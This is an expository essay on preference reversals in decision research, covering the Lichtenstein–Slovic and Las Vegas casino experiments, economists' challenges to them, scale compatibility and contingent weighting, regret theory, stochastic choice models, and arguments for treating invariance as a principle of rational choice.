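A student who is only imagining a sale loses nothing by naming a careless price. In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic used a scheme from *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964). A person owns a bet and states the lowest price at which she would sell it. A random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered; otherwise, she plays it.

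Her price determines whether she sells but not how much she receives, so she has no reason to bargain. For the square-root chooser, an 85% chance of $1,000 is worth $722.50. If she asks for $800 and the offer is $750, she keeps the bet, although she would rather have the $750. If she asks for $650 and the offer is $700, she sells, although she would rather have the bet. If she asks for $722.50, she always gets whichever she prefers, the offer or the bet.

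Small mistakes cost her little under this scheme. Suppose the offers are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 and she asks for $100 too much. Her mistake matters only when the offer falls between $722.50 and $822.50, which happens one time in ten. It then costs her $50 on average, so the expected cost is $5. Someone who finds it tiring to work out her cash equivalent might accept that.

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that the argument for honest pricing also relies on the independence axiom, a version of the cancellation principle. This difficulty apparently went unnoticed for over a decade. When a person names a price, she is in effect choosing one large gamble, in which she gets cash if the offer is high and plays the bet if it is low. She may prefer the bet to $700 when those are her only options, yet not prefer it when either would be one branch of a larger gamble.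 Cancellation rules out this pattern, but a person who violates cancellation might name a price other than her cash equivalent, and her reversal would then not show that she violates procedure invariance. Such violations can't explain the reversals in the first experiment, though, because the students only imagined selling a bet and no random offer followed.

In the third experiment, 14 male undergraduates each did the procedure alone with the experimenter. A roulette wheel settled the bets, and the students received at least 80 cents and at most $8. They saw each pair three times. The third time, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier choices and asked for a final, binding one, and he did the same with the prices. Six of the 14 made the predicted reversal every time they could, and five more made it sometimes. One of them explained that he had picked the bet that was more likely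 to win him some points, but had assessed the $-bet differently when he saw it on its own. When the experimenter later pointed out the reversals, most of these students changed at least one answer, but two refused to change any.

### Whether careless answers could produce the pattern

Lichtenstein and Slovic also asked whether random mistakes alone could have produced their results, which were as follows.

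| Experiment | Chose P-bet, priced P-bet higher | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced $-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: selling, imaginary | 8.5% | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.9% |
| 2: buying, imaginary | 26.1% | 27.1% | 12.7% | 34.1% |
| 3: selling, real | 25.0% | 32.1% | 4.8% | 38.1% |

Suppose that each person has one true ranking of the two bets and sometimes reports it wrongly. Let p be the probability that she truly prefers the P-bet, r the probability that she makes a mistake when choosing, and s the probability that her prices come out in the wrong order. If a, b, c and d are the four proportions in a row of the table, from left to right, then:

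ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

(a + d) − (b + c) = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both error rates and leaves p(1 − p). For the first experiment, this gives 0.026/0.088, or about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, the value it takes when p is one-half, so no combination of true preferences and mistakes fits the data exactly.

The nearest possible value of p is one-half, at which the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, however careless people are. But in the first experiment, one kind made up 42.5% of the answers and the other 3.1%. The difference was also statistically significant in the other two experiments.

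The test assumes that mistakes are equally likely whichever bet a person truly prefers. A model in which people who prefer the P-bet misprice far more often than people who prefer the $-bet could fit the table better. But mistakes that nearly always favour the $-bet are not random, and Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted that people would systematically price the $-bet too high.

### A casino in Las Vegas

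Students playing for a few dollars may not think hard. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972; published in a journal in 1973) describes a version of the experiment in which gamblers at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas staked their own money. A professional dealer ran the game using a computer display and a roulette wheel. Over ten weeks, 44 people completed it, some more than once. They included seven casino dealers, a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

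Players could make each chip worth anything from 5 cents to $5, though none went above 25 cents. The largest win was $83.50 and the largest loss was $82.75. The players first chose between the bets in each pair and played the ones they had chosen, then priced all the bets under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme.

One of the pairs, which Slovic describes, had an expected value of nine chips for each bet:

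- P-bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- $-bet: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Players chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P-bet put a higher price on the $-bet. Across all the favourable pairs, this reversal followed 185 of 229 P-bet choices (81%), while the opposite reversal followed only 25 of 255 $-bet choices (10%).

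Half the pairs consisted of unfavourable bets, made by swapping the wins and losses of the favourable ones. The $-bet now carried a large possible loss, and players could pay the dealer to avoid playing a bet. If people give too much weight to the possible loss when pricing, they should offer more to escape the $-bet than the P-bet, even after choosing the $-bet. This reversal followed 85 of 112 $-bet choices (76%), while the opposite reversal followed 46 of 236 P-bet choices (20%).

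The unfavourable bets help rule out a simpler explanation of the high prices. A gambler might set a high price on every bet because she hopes to gain from it or would rather play than sell. Either motive would raise the price of the $-bet, but with unfavourable bets the predicted reversal requires people to underprice the $-bet.

However, the evidence from the unfavourable bets is weaker than the 76% rate makes it appear. Lichtenstein and Slovic excluded pairs in which one price was negative and the other was zero or positive. This removed 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, compared with 46 of the 530 favourable ones. In 134 of the 182, the player had priced the $-bet positively and the P-bet negatively, which can't count as a predicted reversal whichever bet she chose. If the $-bet was chosen in all 134, including them would lower the rate of predicted reversals from 76% to 35%. However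 the 134 choices were divided, predicted reversals would still have had a higher rate than unpredicted ones, but possibly by only about 10 percentage points.

### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott published the best-known challenge in 1979, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. Slovic quotes their description of the experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 objections and possible artefacts that would make the reversals irrelevant to economic theory. For example, participants might lack an incentive to think, might be indifferent between the bets, or might be affected by the order of the tasks. Participants might also behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, so economists ran the new study.

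Braga describes how Grether and Plott tested the role of incentives. The 1971 experiment with real payoffs had stated its bets in points, and students learned the exact conversion into money only at the end. Participants also played or sold all the bets, so they could have become richer during the experiment and more willing to take risks. Grether and Plott stated the payoffs in dollars. They paid one group a fixed $7. The other group played for real money, and one choice or price drawn at random at the end determined each person's earnings. After choosing a P-bet, participants put a higher price on the $-bet 56% of the time in the fixed-pay group and 70% of the time in the real-money group.

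The words "selling price" may also have led people to bargain, since sellers usually ask for more than they would accept. Grether and Plott therefore asked some participants for the exact sum they would find as good as the bet, without mentioning a sale. Reversals were about as frequent as before. They concluded that the effect was real, and wrote that it suggests "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". This goes well beyond their evidence, because a person whose rankings depend on the procedure may still pursue a goal effectively under each procedure.

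Other economists suspected that the incentives were too weak. Braga reports that Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) multiplied the payoffs by 100 in play money and divided 2,000 Swiss francs among 84 participants according to their winnings. On the four pairs that both studies used, reversals followed 45% of P-bet choices, compared with 67% in Grether and Plott's experiment. When participants repeated the whole task after playing one decision for real, the rate fell slightly, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Reilly (1982) placed $4 on each participant's desk at the start so that losses would feel real. He also told some participants the expected values of the bets, which reduced reversals significantly but left them common.

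Slovic credits Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) with the first experiments to eliminate the effect. These experiments used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The results show that people can learn to make their prices and choices consistent under such conditions, but not what someone will do when she prices a bet for the first time, as subjects do in most experiments on the effect.

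### Choosing and rejecting

Pricing requires a person to produce a number, so it may be unsurprising that she attends to different things than when she chooses. Choosing and rejecting are much more alike. When a person must end up with one of two options, rejecting the first is the same as choosing the second. Procedure invariance then requires that the share of people who choose an option and the share who reject it add up to 100%.

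In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir compared choosing with rejecting in eight problems, one of them about parental custody. Some people decided which parent should receive custody, and others decided which should be denied it. One parent was fairly unremarkable, and the other, the "enriched" option, had more good features and more bad ones. Shafir argued that people look for reasons to choose when they are choosing and reasons to reject when they are rejecting, so good features weigh more in the first task and bad features in the second. The enriched parent offers more reasons of both kinds, so people may favour that parent both when awarding custody and when denying it. If, to use invented figures, 60% would award custody to the enriched parent and 55% would deny it, the total is 115%, whereas consistent answers would total about 100%.

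Later attempts to repeat Shafir's results have mostly failed. The Many Labs 2 project of 2018 found a small difference in the opposite direction, and FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replications, lists it as a failed replication. In *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 participants and replicated the original finding in only two.

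Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that a close copy of an old problem can be a poor test because people may now see its features differently. The effect depends on people seeing some features as clearly good and others as clearly bad. If a feature that counted as an advantage in 1993 no longer does, the copy doesn't present the same problem. Shafir and Cheek report that new versions with updated features fully replicate the original findings.

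The objection is reasonable, but it makes the effect harder to test, since any failure to find it might be due to outdated features. In a fair test, other people would rate the features first, and independent researchers would then run the problems without further changes. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) compares the 1993 and 2021 results and argues for a different explanation of the effect from Shafir's. The choosing-and-rejecting effect may be real in some problems, but it is much less well established than the gap between choosing and pricing.

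### How large and how general the effect is

Researchers measure the choosing-and-pricing reversal as a share of either all answers or P-bet choices alone. In the first 1971 experiment, the predicted reversal occurred in 42.5% of all answers and 83% of P-bet choices. The second measure counts only P-bet choices because only people who have chosen the P-bet can make the predicted reversal. Grether and Plott's 70% is also a share of P-bet choices.

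Experimenters design the pairs of bets to bring out the conflict, with similar expected values and very different prizes, so neither figure estimates how often prices and choices would conflict for two bets picked at random. In the 1971 experiment with 49 pairs, 40 of the 66 students reversed on the pair that produced the most reversals. The $-bet in that pair had a much larger prize than the P-bet ($9.20 against $1.10) and a much larger loss ($2.00 against $0.10).

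The asymmetry between the two kinds of reversal is better evidence that choosing and pricing produce different rankings than the rate of either kind, because random mistakes alone don't explain it. The asymmetry appeared with imaginary and real payoffs, and among students and casino gamblers, in the experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, Grether and Plott, and Pommerehne and his co-authors.

Reversals are less common when the prizes aren't money. In an experiment Slovic describes, the reversal rate was 24% for prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant, compared with 41% for cash prizes. Practice may also reduce reversals. Harold Lindman found in 1971 that by the sixth time people went through his experiment, their prices had become more consistent with their choices.

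The effect doesn't depend on risk. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people compared receiving $1,600 in a year and a half with receiving $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

Choosing and pricing can also produce different rankings when the options are not payments. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) compared improvements in air quality with improvements in commodities. People favored cleaner air more when they chose which improvement was more valuable to them than when they stated how much they would pay for each. A government that surveys willingness to pay could therefore give clean air a lower priority than one that asks people to choose.

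## What causes preference reversals

When a person chooses the P-bet but puts a higher price on the $-bet, either her preferences run in a circle or her prices conflict with her choices. To see why, take any sum of money X between her two prices. She priced the $-bet above X, so if procedure invariance holds, she prefers the $-bet to X. She priced the P-bet below X, so she prefers X to the P-bet. But she also chose the P-bet over the $-bet, which completes a cycle:

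P-bet over $-bet, $-bet over X, X over P-bet.

If her preferences don't form this cycle, procedure invariance has failed for at least one of the bets. She may have priced the $-bet above X although she would rather have X, or priced the P-bet below X although she would rather have the bet. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by offering her a choice between X and each bet.

### Adding a sure sum

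Tversky and colleagues diagnosed the causes of preference reversals in a 1990 paper. Their experiment, as described in Slovic, Griffin and Tversky's *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, used 18 sets of options, each with a P-bet, a $-bet and a sure sum X. The diagnosis covers the cases in which someone made the predicted reversal and X fell between their prices for the two bets.

Suppose the P-bet is a 35/36 chance of $4 and the $-bet is an 11/36 chance of $16. A person chooses the P-bet, but prices it at $3.50 and the $-bet at $6. If X is $3.80, her other two choices can combine in four ways:

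| $-bet or $3.80? | P-bet or $3.80? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $3.80 | Cycle: both prices match her choices |
| $3.80 | $3.80 | She overpriced the $-bet |
| $-bet | P-bet | She underpriced the P-bet |
| $3.80 | P-bet | She overpriced the $-bet and underpriced the P-bet |

Of 620 such cases, about 10% were cycles and 90% were failures of procedure invariance. By far the most common pattern was overpricing the $-bet alone. People underpriced the P-bet alone in less than 10% of the cases, so they overpriced the $-bet, with or without underpricing the P-bet, in more than 80%. "Overpriced" here means only that the price was too high to be consistent with the person's choices, which may not reflect what the person wants any better than the prices do.

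Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, object that a cycle may appear only when X falls within a limited range, which an experimenter who fixes X in advance can miss. This doesn't help a theory on which people price accurately, because any X between two accurate prices would reveal the cycle. But the experimenter could miss cycles in people who also overprice. If someone's preferences cycle only for values of X between $3.51 and $4.56, but she asks $8 for the $-bet, an X of $6 will reveal only the overpricing. The 10% could therefore understate how many people have cyclical preferences, but these people would still be overpricing.

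### Regret as a source of cycles

Regret theory, which David Bell proposed in 1982 and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed independently, explains how a person could have cyclic preferences and still report them accurately. The person compares two options outcome by outcome and considers how she would feel if the option she rejected had done better. Large differences between outcomes have a disproportionately large effect on her choice.

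For illustration, suppose that one of three equally likely balls determines what each option pays:

| Ball | $-bet | P-bet | Sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 | $6 | $4 |
| 2 | $0 | $6 | $4 |
| 3 | $0 | $0 | $4 |

If each difference counts as its square, the $-bet beats the sure sum by 49 to 32, because it is $7 ahead on ball 1 and $4 behind on each of the others. The sure sum beats the P-bet by 16 to 8, because it is $4 ahead on ball 3 and $2 behind on each of the others. But the P-bet beats the $-bet by 36 to 25, because it is $6 ahead on ball 2 and $5 behind on ball 1. The person would accurately price the $-bet at about $4.56 and the P-bet at about $3.51, although she chooses the P-bet over the $-bet.

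In a 1991 experiment, Loomes and his co-authors found more of these cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts than in the opposite direction. But only a minority of all responses were cyclical, and Sopher and Gigliotti argued in 1993 that random variation in people's choices could have produced the pattern.

Loomes and Pogrebna show how a person with transitive underlying preferences could still produce cycles. Suppose that, over many repetitions, someone chooses each bet half the time and has the same cash equivalent for both, but her choices vary more when the $-bet is one of the options. When offered a sum somewhat above that cash equivalent, she still takes the $-bet 27% of the time but the P-bet only 7%. If her choices are independent, the cycle that matches the usual reversal has a probability of about 12.6% (0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5), and the opposite cycle has a probability of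 about 2.6% (0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5). Some of the cycles in the 1990 diagnosis may likewise have come from people whose underlying preferences were transitive.

Another problem for regret theory is that it allows ordinary reversals but not what Peter Fishburn called strong reversals, in which a person chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet above the most that the P-bet could pay. If the P-bet pays at most £12 and she prices the $-bet at £15, her price implies that she would rather have the $-bet than a certain £12, and a certain £12 is better than the P-bet. Loomes and Pogrebna found many strong reversals.

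### Whether the payment scheme creates the reversals

Other economists argued in the 1980s that people's preferences might be transitive and the same under both procedures, but that people might give misleading answers because of how experimenters paid them. When one answer drawn at random determines a person's earnings, all her answers together form one large gamble. Charles Holt pointed out that if she violates the independence axiom, the answers that make this gamble most attractive to her may differ from those she would give if asked each question alone.

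Edi Karni and Zvi Safra made a similar argument about the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme. Uzi Segal kept a form of independence and dropped reduction, the assumption that people treat a two-stage gamble like the one-stage gamble they would get by multiplying out the probabilities. The scheme is a two-stage gamble because a random offer is drawn first and the bet may then be played. Someone who doesn't multiply the probabilities across the stages may do best by naming a price other than her cash equivalent.

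Tversky and colleagues tested these explanations with an ordinal payoff scheme, in which only the order of a participant's prices matters. The experimenter drew a pair of bets at random, and the participant had an even chance of playing the bet she had chosen from the pair or the one she had priced higher. The scheme involved no sales of bets and no random offers.

Under this scheme, someone whose choice and prices agree is certain to play the bet she prefers from the pair. If they conflict, she in effect gets a coin toss between the two bets. A person who violates independence might prefer the coin toss to either bet. But she gets the same coin toss whether she chooses the P-bet and prices the $-bet higher or chooses the $-bet and prices the P-bet higher, so that preference can't explain why one reversal is so much more common than the other.

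Reversals persisted under the ordinal scheme. They also persisted in a 1989 test by Cox and Epstein, which Collins and James (2015) describe in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*. Participants priced two bets, played the one they had priced higher, and sold the other to the experimenters for a flat fee. This procedure also removed the random offers.

The ordinal scheme gives people no reason to state the right amount as long as their prices are in the right order. Loomes and Pogrebna therefore argue that these prices can't safely be used to measure how far people overprice a bet. But when they returned to the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme, which does reward accurate amounts, they also found that people greatly overpriced the $-bet relative to their choices.

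### Why prices favour the larger prize

The leading explanation for the overpricing is scale compatibility, the hypothesis that a feature of an option influences an answer more when both are on the same scale. Prices and prizes are both sums of money, so the prize should count for more when people price a bet than when they choose between bets.

Slovic and colleagues expect this because translating a feature into different units takes extra mental work, which may reduce its influence, and because asking for an answer in certain units may draw attention to information in those units. They compare the effect to using a stove, which is easier when the knobs are laid out like the burners.

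They first tested the idea on predictions, where preferences play no part. For each of 12 large companies, they gave 77 Stanford students its 1986 market value in dollars and its rank by profit in 1987. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Both groups were predicting the same thing, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

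In 21 pairs of companies, one company had the higher market value and the other had the better profit rank. Students who answered in dollars favoured the company with the higher market value 72% of the time, compared with 39% for those who answered in ranks. The same thing happened when 258 people predicted students' performance in a history course from a letter grade in one course and a class rank in another. Those who predicted a grade favoured the student with the better letter grade 58% of the time, compared with 42% for those who predicted a rank.

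Anchoring may explain part of the compatibility effect: people start from a number already in the right units and adjust it too little. To test this, Slovic and colleagues asked 78 other students only which of two students would get the higher grade, or which would get the higher rank. Those asked about grades chose the student who already had the better grade 56% of the time, compared with 49% for those asked about rank. This gap was much smaller than with numerical answers, but still statistically significant. Compatibility can therefore have some effect without a number to anchor on, though anchoring probably adds to it.

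### The contingent weighting model

Tversky and colleagues expressed the hypothesis in a contingent weighting model, so called because the weight of a feature depends on the elicitation procedure. Let a bet offer a probability p of winning a prize x. When people choose, they pick the bet with the higher value of:

log p + a log x

When they price bets, they give the higher price to the bet with the higher value of:

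log p + b log x

The numbers a and b are the weights of the prize relative to the probability. Scale compatibility implies that b is larger than a.

Take a P-bet with a 28/36 chance of $10 and a $-bet with a 3/36 chance of $100. The P-bet has a probability 28/3 times as high, and the $-bet has a prize 10 times as large. The P-bet therefore ranks higher when the weight on the prize is below:

log(28/3) / log(10) = 0.97

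Above 0.97, the $-bet ranks higher, so someone with a = 0.8 and b = 1.1 chooses the P-bet but puts a higher price on the $-bet.

The model also gives the sum of money that ranks equal to each bet. For a weight of a, this sum is x × p^(1/a), which gives the following amounts:

| Procedure | P-bet | $-bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing, a = 0.8 | $7.30 | $4.48 |
| Pricing, b = 1.1 | $7.96 | $10.45 |

Going from choosing to pricing raises the value of the P-bet by 9% but more than doubles the value of the $-bet. The change is larger for the $-bet because its probability of winning is lower. A near-certain prize of $10 is worth about $10 however much weight the prize has, but the value of an unlikely prize depends heavily on how much the low probability reduces it. The model thus explains why there was so much overpricing of $-bets in the diagnosis, but it doesn't explain the occasional underpricing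 of P-bets.

When Tversky and colleagues estimated the two weights for each of 179 people, b was larger than a for 87% of them. This is weaker support than it seems, because they estimated the weights from the same choices and prices that contained the reversals. If people favour the $-bet more when pricing than when choosing, b will generally come out larger than a, whatever the reason. A better test is to change the units of the prizes or the answers and see whether the reversals change too.

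### Changing the prizes and the answers

If reversals occur because prices and prizes are both in money, they should be less common when the prizes are something else. The experiment with cinema passes and dinners tested this, and reversals were less common than with cash. The 248 students chose the P-bet about equally often with cash prizes (63%) and other prizes (66%), so the drop in reversals came from how they priced the bets. Slovic and colleagues didn't expect reversals to disappear, because people can still estimate what a dinner or a holiday is worth in money.

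The experiment with delayed payments also tested whether money counts for more when people judge an option by itself, since they see two options together when choosing but one at a time when pricing. In the original experiment, 52% of responses showed the predicted reversal and 3% showed the opposite. Slovic and colleagues then had 184 new students choose between the same payments and rate the attractiveness of each one from 0 to 20.

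The students rated the payments one at a time, but their ratings usually agreed with their choices. They chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and rated it higher 76% of the time, and only 11% of responses showed a reversal. Judging options one at a time is therefore not enough to cause preference reversals, which largely disappeared when students didn't have to answer with a sum of money.

In another experiment, Slovic and colleagues used a matching task, in which people fill in a missing number to make two bets equally attractive. Some participants filled in a missing probability, such as the chance of winning $125 that would be as good as a 33/36 chance of winning $50. Anyone who answered more than 18/36 implicitly preferred the 33/36 chance of $50 to an 18/36 chance of $125. Other participants filled in a missing prize. All 200 participants also chose between the bets and priced them.

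| Procedure | Answers favouring the P-bet |
|---|---|
| Choosing | 76% |
| Filling in a probability | 73% |
| Filling in a prize | 49% |
| Pricing | 37% |

Scale compatibility predicts the 24-point gap between the two kinds of matching, because people do the same task in both but put more weight on the feature they are filling in. The gap between choosing and pricing fell from 42 points to 24 when the prizes were about 25 times as large.

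### Why choices favour the better chance

Scale compatibility doesn't explain why choosing gave almost the same result as filling in a probability. A choice is neither a probability nor a sum of money, so people choosing should give neither feature extra weight. The figure for choosing should then be about halfway between the figures for the two matching tasks, at roughly 61%, but it was 15 points higher.

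Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the prominence effect, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic demonstrated in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). People give more weight to the more important feature when they choose between options than when they match them. Suppose a shopper cares more about quality than price. When choosing between a good washing machine and a cheaper, worse one, she can simply take the better machine. But to say what price would make the better machine as attractive as the cheaper one, she must work out what the extra quality is worth in money. Her answer may be below the better machine's actual price, which implies that she should buy the cheaper one.

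For bets, this explanation works only if people consider the chance of winning more important than the prize. Slovic and colleagues at first saw no reason to assume this. They changed their minds because of the matching results, so those results can't also test the assumption. The assumption did have some independent support, since the chance of winning also has the most influence on how attractive people rate a bet.

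The table allows a rough estimate of how much each effect contributes. If people would favour the P-bet 61% of the time under a neutral procedure, then prominence raises that rate by 15 points in choosing and compatibility lowers it by 24 points in pricing, which together make up the 39-point gap. This estimate assumes that compatibility is equally strong in both directions and that prominence affects only choices, and there isn't much evidence for either assumption.

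Researchers disagree about what produces the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* attributes it to the kind of thinking a task encourages. People favoured the option better on the most important feature more often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or stated values in money. Ratings fell in between. On this view, a qualitative question leads people to reason qualitatively, for example by asking which option is better on the most important feature, while a quantitative question leads them to weigh one feature against another.

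*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that what matters is the purpose of the task, not whether it is qualitative or quantitative. People give the most important feature more weight when they need to tell options apart than when they need to make them equal. Both explanations can account for the difference between choosing and matching, because choosing is a qualitative task that separates options and matching is a quantitative task that equates them. Testing one explanation against the other requires tasks that pair these properties differently, such as a quantitative task whose purpose is to separate the options.

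### Unsure and variable answers

Other explanations start from the fact that people often don't know exactly what a bet is worth to them. In 1986, MacCrimmon and Smith pointed out that people who are unsure can plausibly name a higher price for the $-bet than for the P-bet. If the $-bet offers a 30% chance of £40 and the P-bet offers a 70% chance of £15, someone could price the $-bet as high as £40 without being obviously wrong, but the P-bet only as high as £15. Someone who picks a number from the plausible range for each bet will therefore tend to price the $-bet higher, whichever bet she prefers.

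This explanation predicts that the opposite reversal, in which a person chooses the $-bet but gives the P-bet the higher value, should become more common when people value the bets in probabilities. Suppose a person has to say what chance of winning £60 would be as good as each bet. A sensible answer can be as high as 70% for the P-bet but only 30% for the $-bet, so the P-bet now has more room for a high answer.

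Butler and Loomes found in 2007 that the more common direction of reversal depended on whether people stated values in money or in probabilities. According to figures that Collins and James report, people made the usual reversal in 50% of cases and the opposite one in 1% when they stated values in money, compared with 5% and 18% when they stated them in probabilities. The range of answers people find plausible could explain this shift, but scale compatibility also predicts it, because a question about probability should lead people to give more weight to the chance of winning. The results therefore can't show whether the cause is the range of plausible answers or the units.

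Collins and James tested whether random variation could account for the reversals that remain after a change of units. They used a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which a person has stable preferences that satisfy expected utility theory but expresses them with some randomness. The probability that she chooses bet A over bet B is:

φ(u(A) − u(L)) / [φ(u(A) − u(L)) + φ(u(B) − u(L))]

Here u is expected utility, and L is the best gamble that both A and B match or beat at every level of winnings. The function φ never falls as its input rises, and φ(0) is 0. If A is better than B in this sense, then L is B itself, the second term is 0, and she always chooses A. Otherwise her choices vary. Her prices also vary, because each price in the model is a random draw from a range of values that her choices would support.

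Sixty participants chose between bets and valued them in two ways. In the usual task, they named a selling price for a bet. In the other, they owned a sum of money and named the lowest chance of winning at which they would exchange it for a bet. Reversal rates were averaged over the four pairs of bets that could produce the usual reversal in both tasks.

| Answer and type of reversal | Observed | Model |
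|---|---|---|
| Money, usual reversal | 43% | 20% |
| Money, opposite reversal | 5% | 20% |
| Probability, usual reversal | 21% | 29% |

When people answered in probabilities instead of money, the usual reversal happened half as often, and the model can account for all the reversals that remained. Collins and James conclude that the units and random variation together explain the effect. But when people answered in money, they made the usual reversal about nine times as often as the opposite one, while the model predicts equal numbers of each. Random variation can explain why people are inconsistent, but it didn't explain why nearly all the reversals in this experiment went in the same direction.

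Collins and James also warn against treating fewer reversals as a sign of better reasoning. Participants who answered in probabilities were more likely to value a plainly worse bet above a better one.

### Asking the same questions repeatedly

Loomes and Pogrebna separated random variation from the effect of the procedure by asking people the same questions several times. In their main experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose between each bet and various sure sums, four times for each sum. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum at which a person would pick the bet half the time. This gave them a value for each bet without asking anyone for a price.

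The same people also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider to the sum they considered as good as the bet. The slider always started at zero, and the instructions did not mention prices, buying or selling. Loomes and Pogrebna took the median of each person's four values for each bet, which reduces the influence of an occasional careless answer.

| Source of the values | Usual reversal | Opposite reversal |
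|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person |
| Direct valuation | 117 people | 1 person |

Random variation does not seem to be the main cause of the usual reversal. If it were, combining each person's answers should have made the reversal much less common, but 64% of participants still made it when they valued the bets directly. Cycles among the choices were also too rare to be the main cause. Twelve people showed a cycle of the kind that regret theory predicts, about a tenth as many as made the usual reversal with direct values. That proportion is close to the 10% in the 1990 diagnosis, although this study counted people and the 1990 diagnosis counted individual response patterns.

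Of the 117 people, 85 made strong reversals. They chose the P-bet all eight times but valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most that the P-bet could pay. The $-bet had an expected value of £12.50, so a person could exceed £12 just by stating its expected value. Most gave higher values than that, and the average direct value across all participants was £18.32.

The average value of the $-bet was 2.8 times as high with direct valuation as with repeated choices (£18.32 against £6.55), while the average value of the P-bet was only 8.4% higher (£8.87 against £8.18). The 1990 study had found some underpricing of P-bets, but Loomes and Pogrebna found slight overpricing, as the contingent weighting model implies. However, if the model's weights are set to multiply the value of the $-bet by 2.8, they raise the value of the P-bet by about 18%, roughly twice the observed increase.

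An earlier experiment suggests that the effect appears at full strength only when people think of the task as valuation. In 1990, Bostic and co-authors found each person's cash equivalent through a series of choices, with each sum depending on the previous answer. Reversals became less common, but the usual direction still predominated for two of the four pairs of bets. They suspected that people had noticed the purpose of the series and started thinking about prices. When they hid the series among unrelated questions, the imbalance shrank further, though only 21 people took part.

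It is still unclear how people value a bet. Johnson and Busemeyer proposed in 2005 that people compare the bet with a starting sum, such as half the prize, and adjust the sum until they can no longer tell which they prefer. If they started from half the prize in the Warwick bets, they would start at £25 for the $-bet and £6 for the P-bet. Stopping too soon would then lead them to value the $-bet too high and the P-bet too low. Loomes and Pogrebna found instead that people valued the P-bet slightly too high. The model could fit this result if people started from the full prize.

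The model has a more serious problem. If people value a bet by making a series of silent choices, those whose choices imply a high value for it should also state a high value. But the rank correlation between the implied and stated values of the $-bet was only 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. By contrast, the correlation between people's stated values for two different $-bets was 0.92, which suggests that they had a settled way of valuing such bets that had little to do with how they chose.

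## The case for treating invariance as a requirement

Whether people are wrong to violate invariance is a separate question from why they do it. Defenders of invariance argue that only outcomes should count in a choice, that people accept the principle once they think about it, and that anyone who violates it can end up paying for nothing.

### Only outcomes matter

Tversky and Kahneman base description invariance on an intuition about outcomes, which they relate to what the economist Peter Hammond calls consequentialism. Written out as an argument, it runs:

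1. A person's reasons for choosing one option over another come only from the possible outcomes of the options and the probabilities of those outcomes.
2. Equivalent descriptions of an option give it the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
3. Therefore, a change of description gives her no reason to choose differently.

Braga supports procedure invariance by building a similar idea into the definition of rational choice. On this definition, a rational person evaluates the consequences of her possible actions regardless of the process that leads from an action to its consequence. A bet pays the same whether she chose it or kept it by naming a high selling price.

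Suppose a shop charges $100 in cash and $103 by card. It can call the $3 a discount for cash or a surcharge for cards, but the prices are the same under either label. Yet the economist Richard Thaler observed in 1980 that people find it easier to forgo a discount than to accept a surcharge. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the credit card lobby reputedly insists on calling the difference a discount. If only the bill matters, the label gives a customer no reason to change how she pays.

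However, this argument shows only that a chooser has no reason to choose differently under different descriptions, whereas invariance requires her to choose alike. If two options are equally good for her, she can take one under one description and the other under another without going against any reason she has. To reach invariance, the argument needs a further premise that one of the options is better for her. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, identify this as a hidden assumption of invariance and argue that it often fails. They also argue that a listener can learn something about the outcomes from a speaker's wording, which gives her a reason to respond to it.

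The argument also depends on what counts as an outcome, because its first premise is plausible only if outcomes include everything the person cares about. Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A customer who resents surcharges might count the resentment as part of what happens to her. Paying $103 with a surcharge is then a different outcome from paying $103 and missing a discount, so the second premise is false in her case. Braga treats procedures similarly, counting any aspect of the process that people care about among the consequences.

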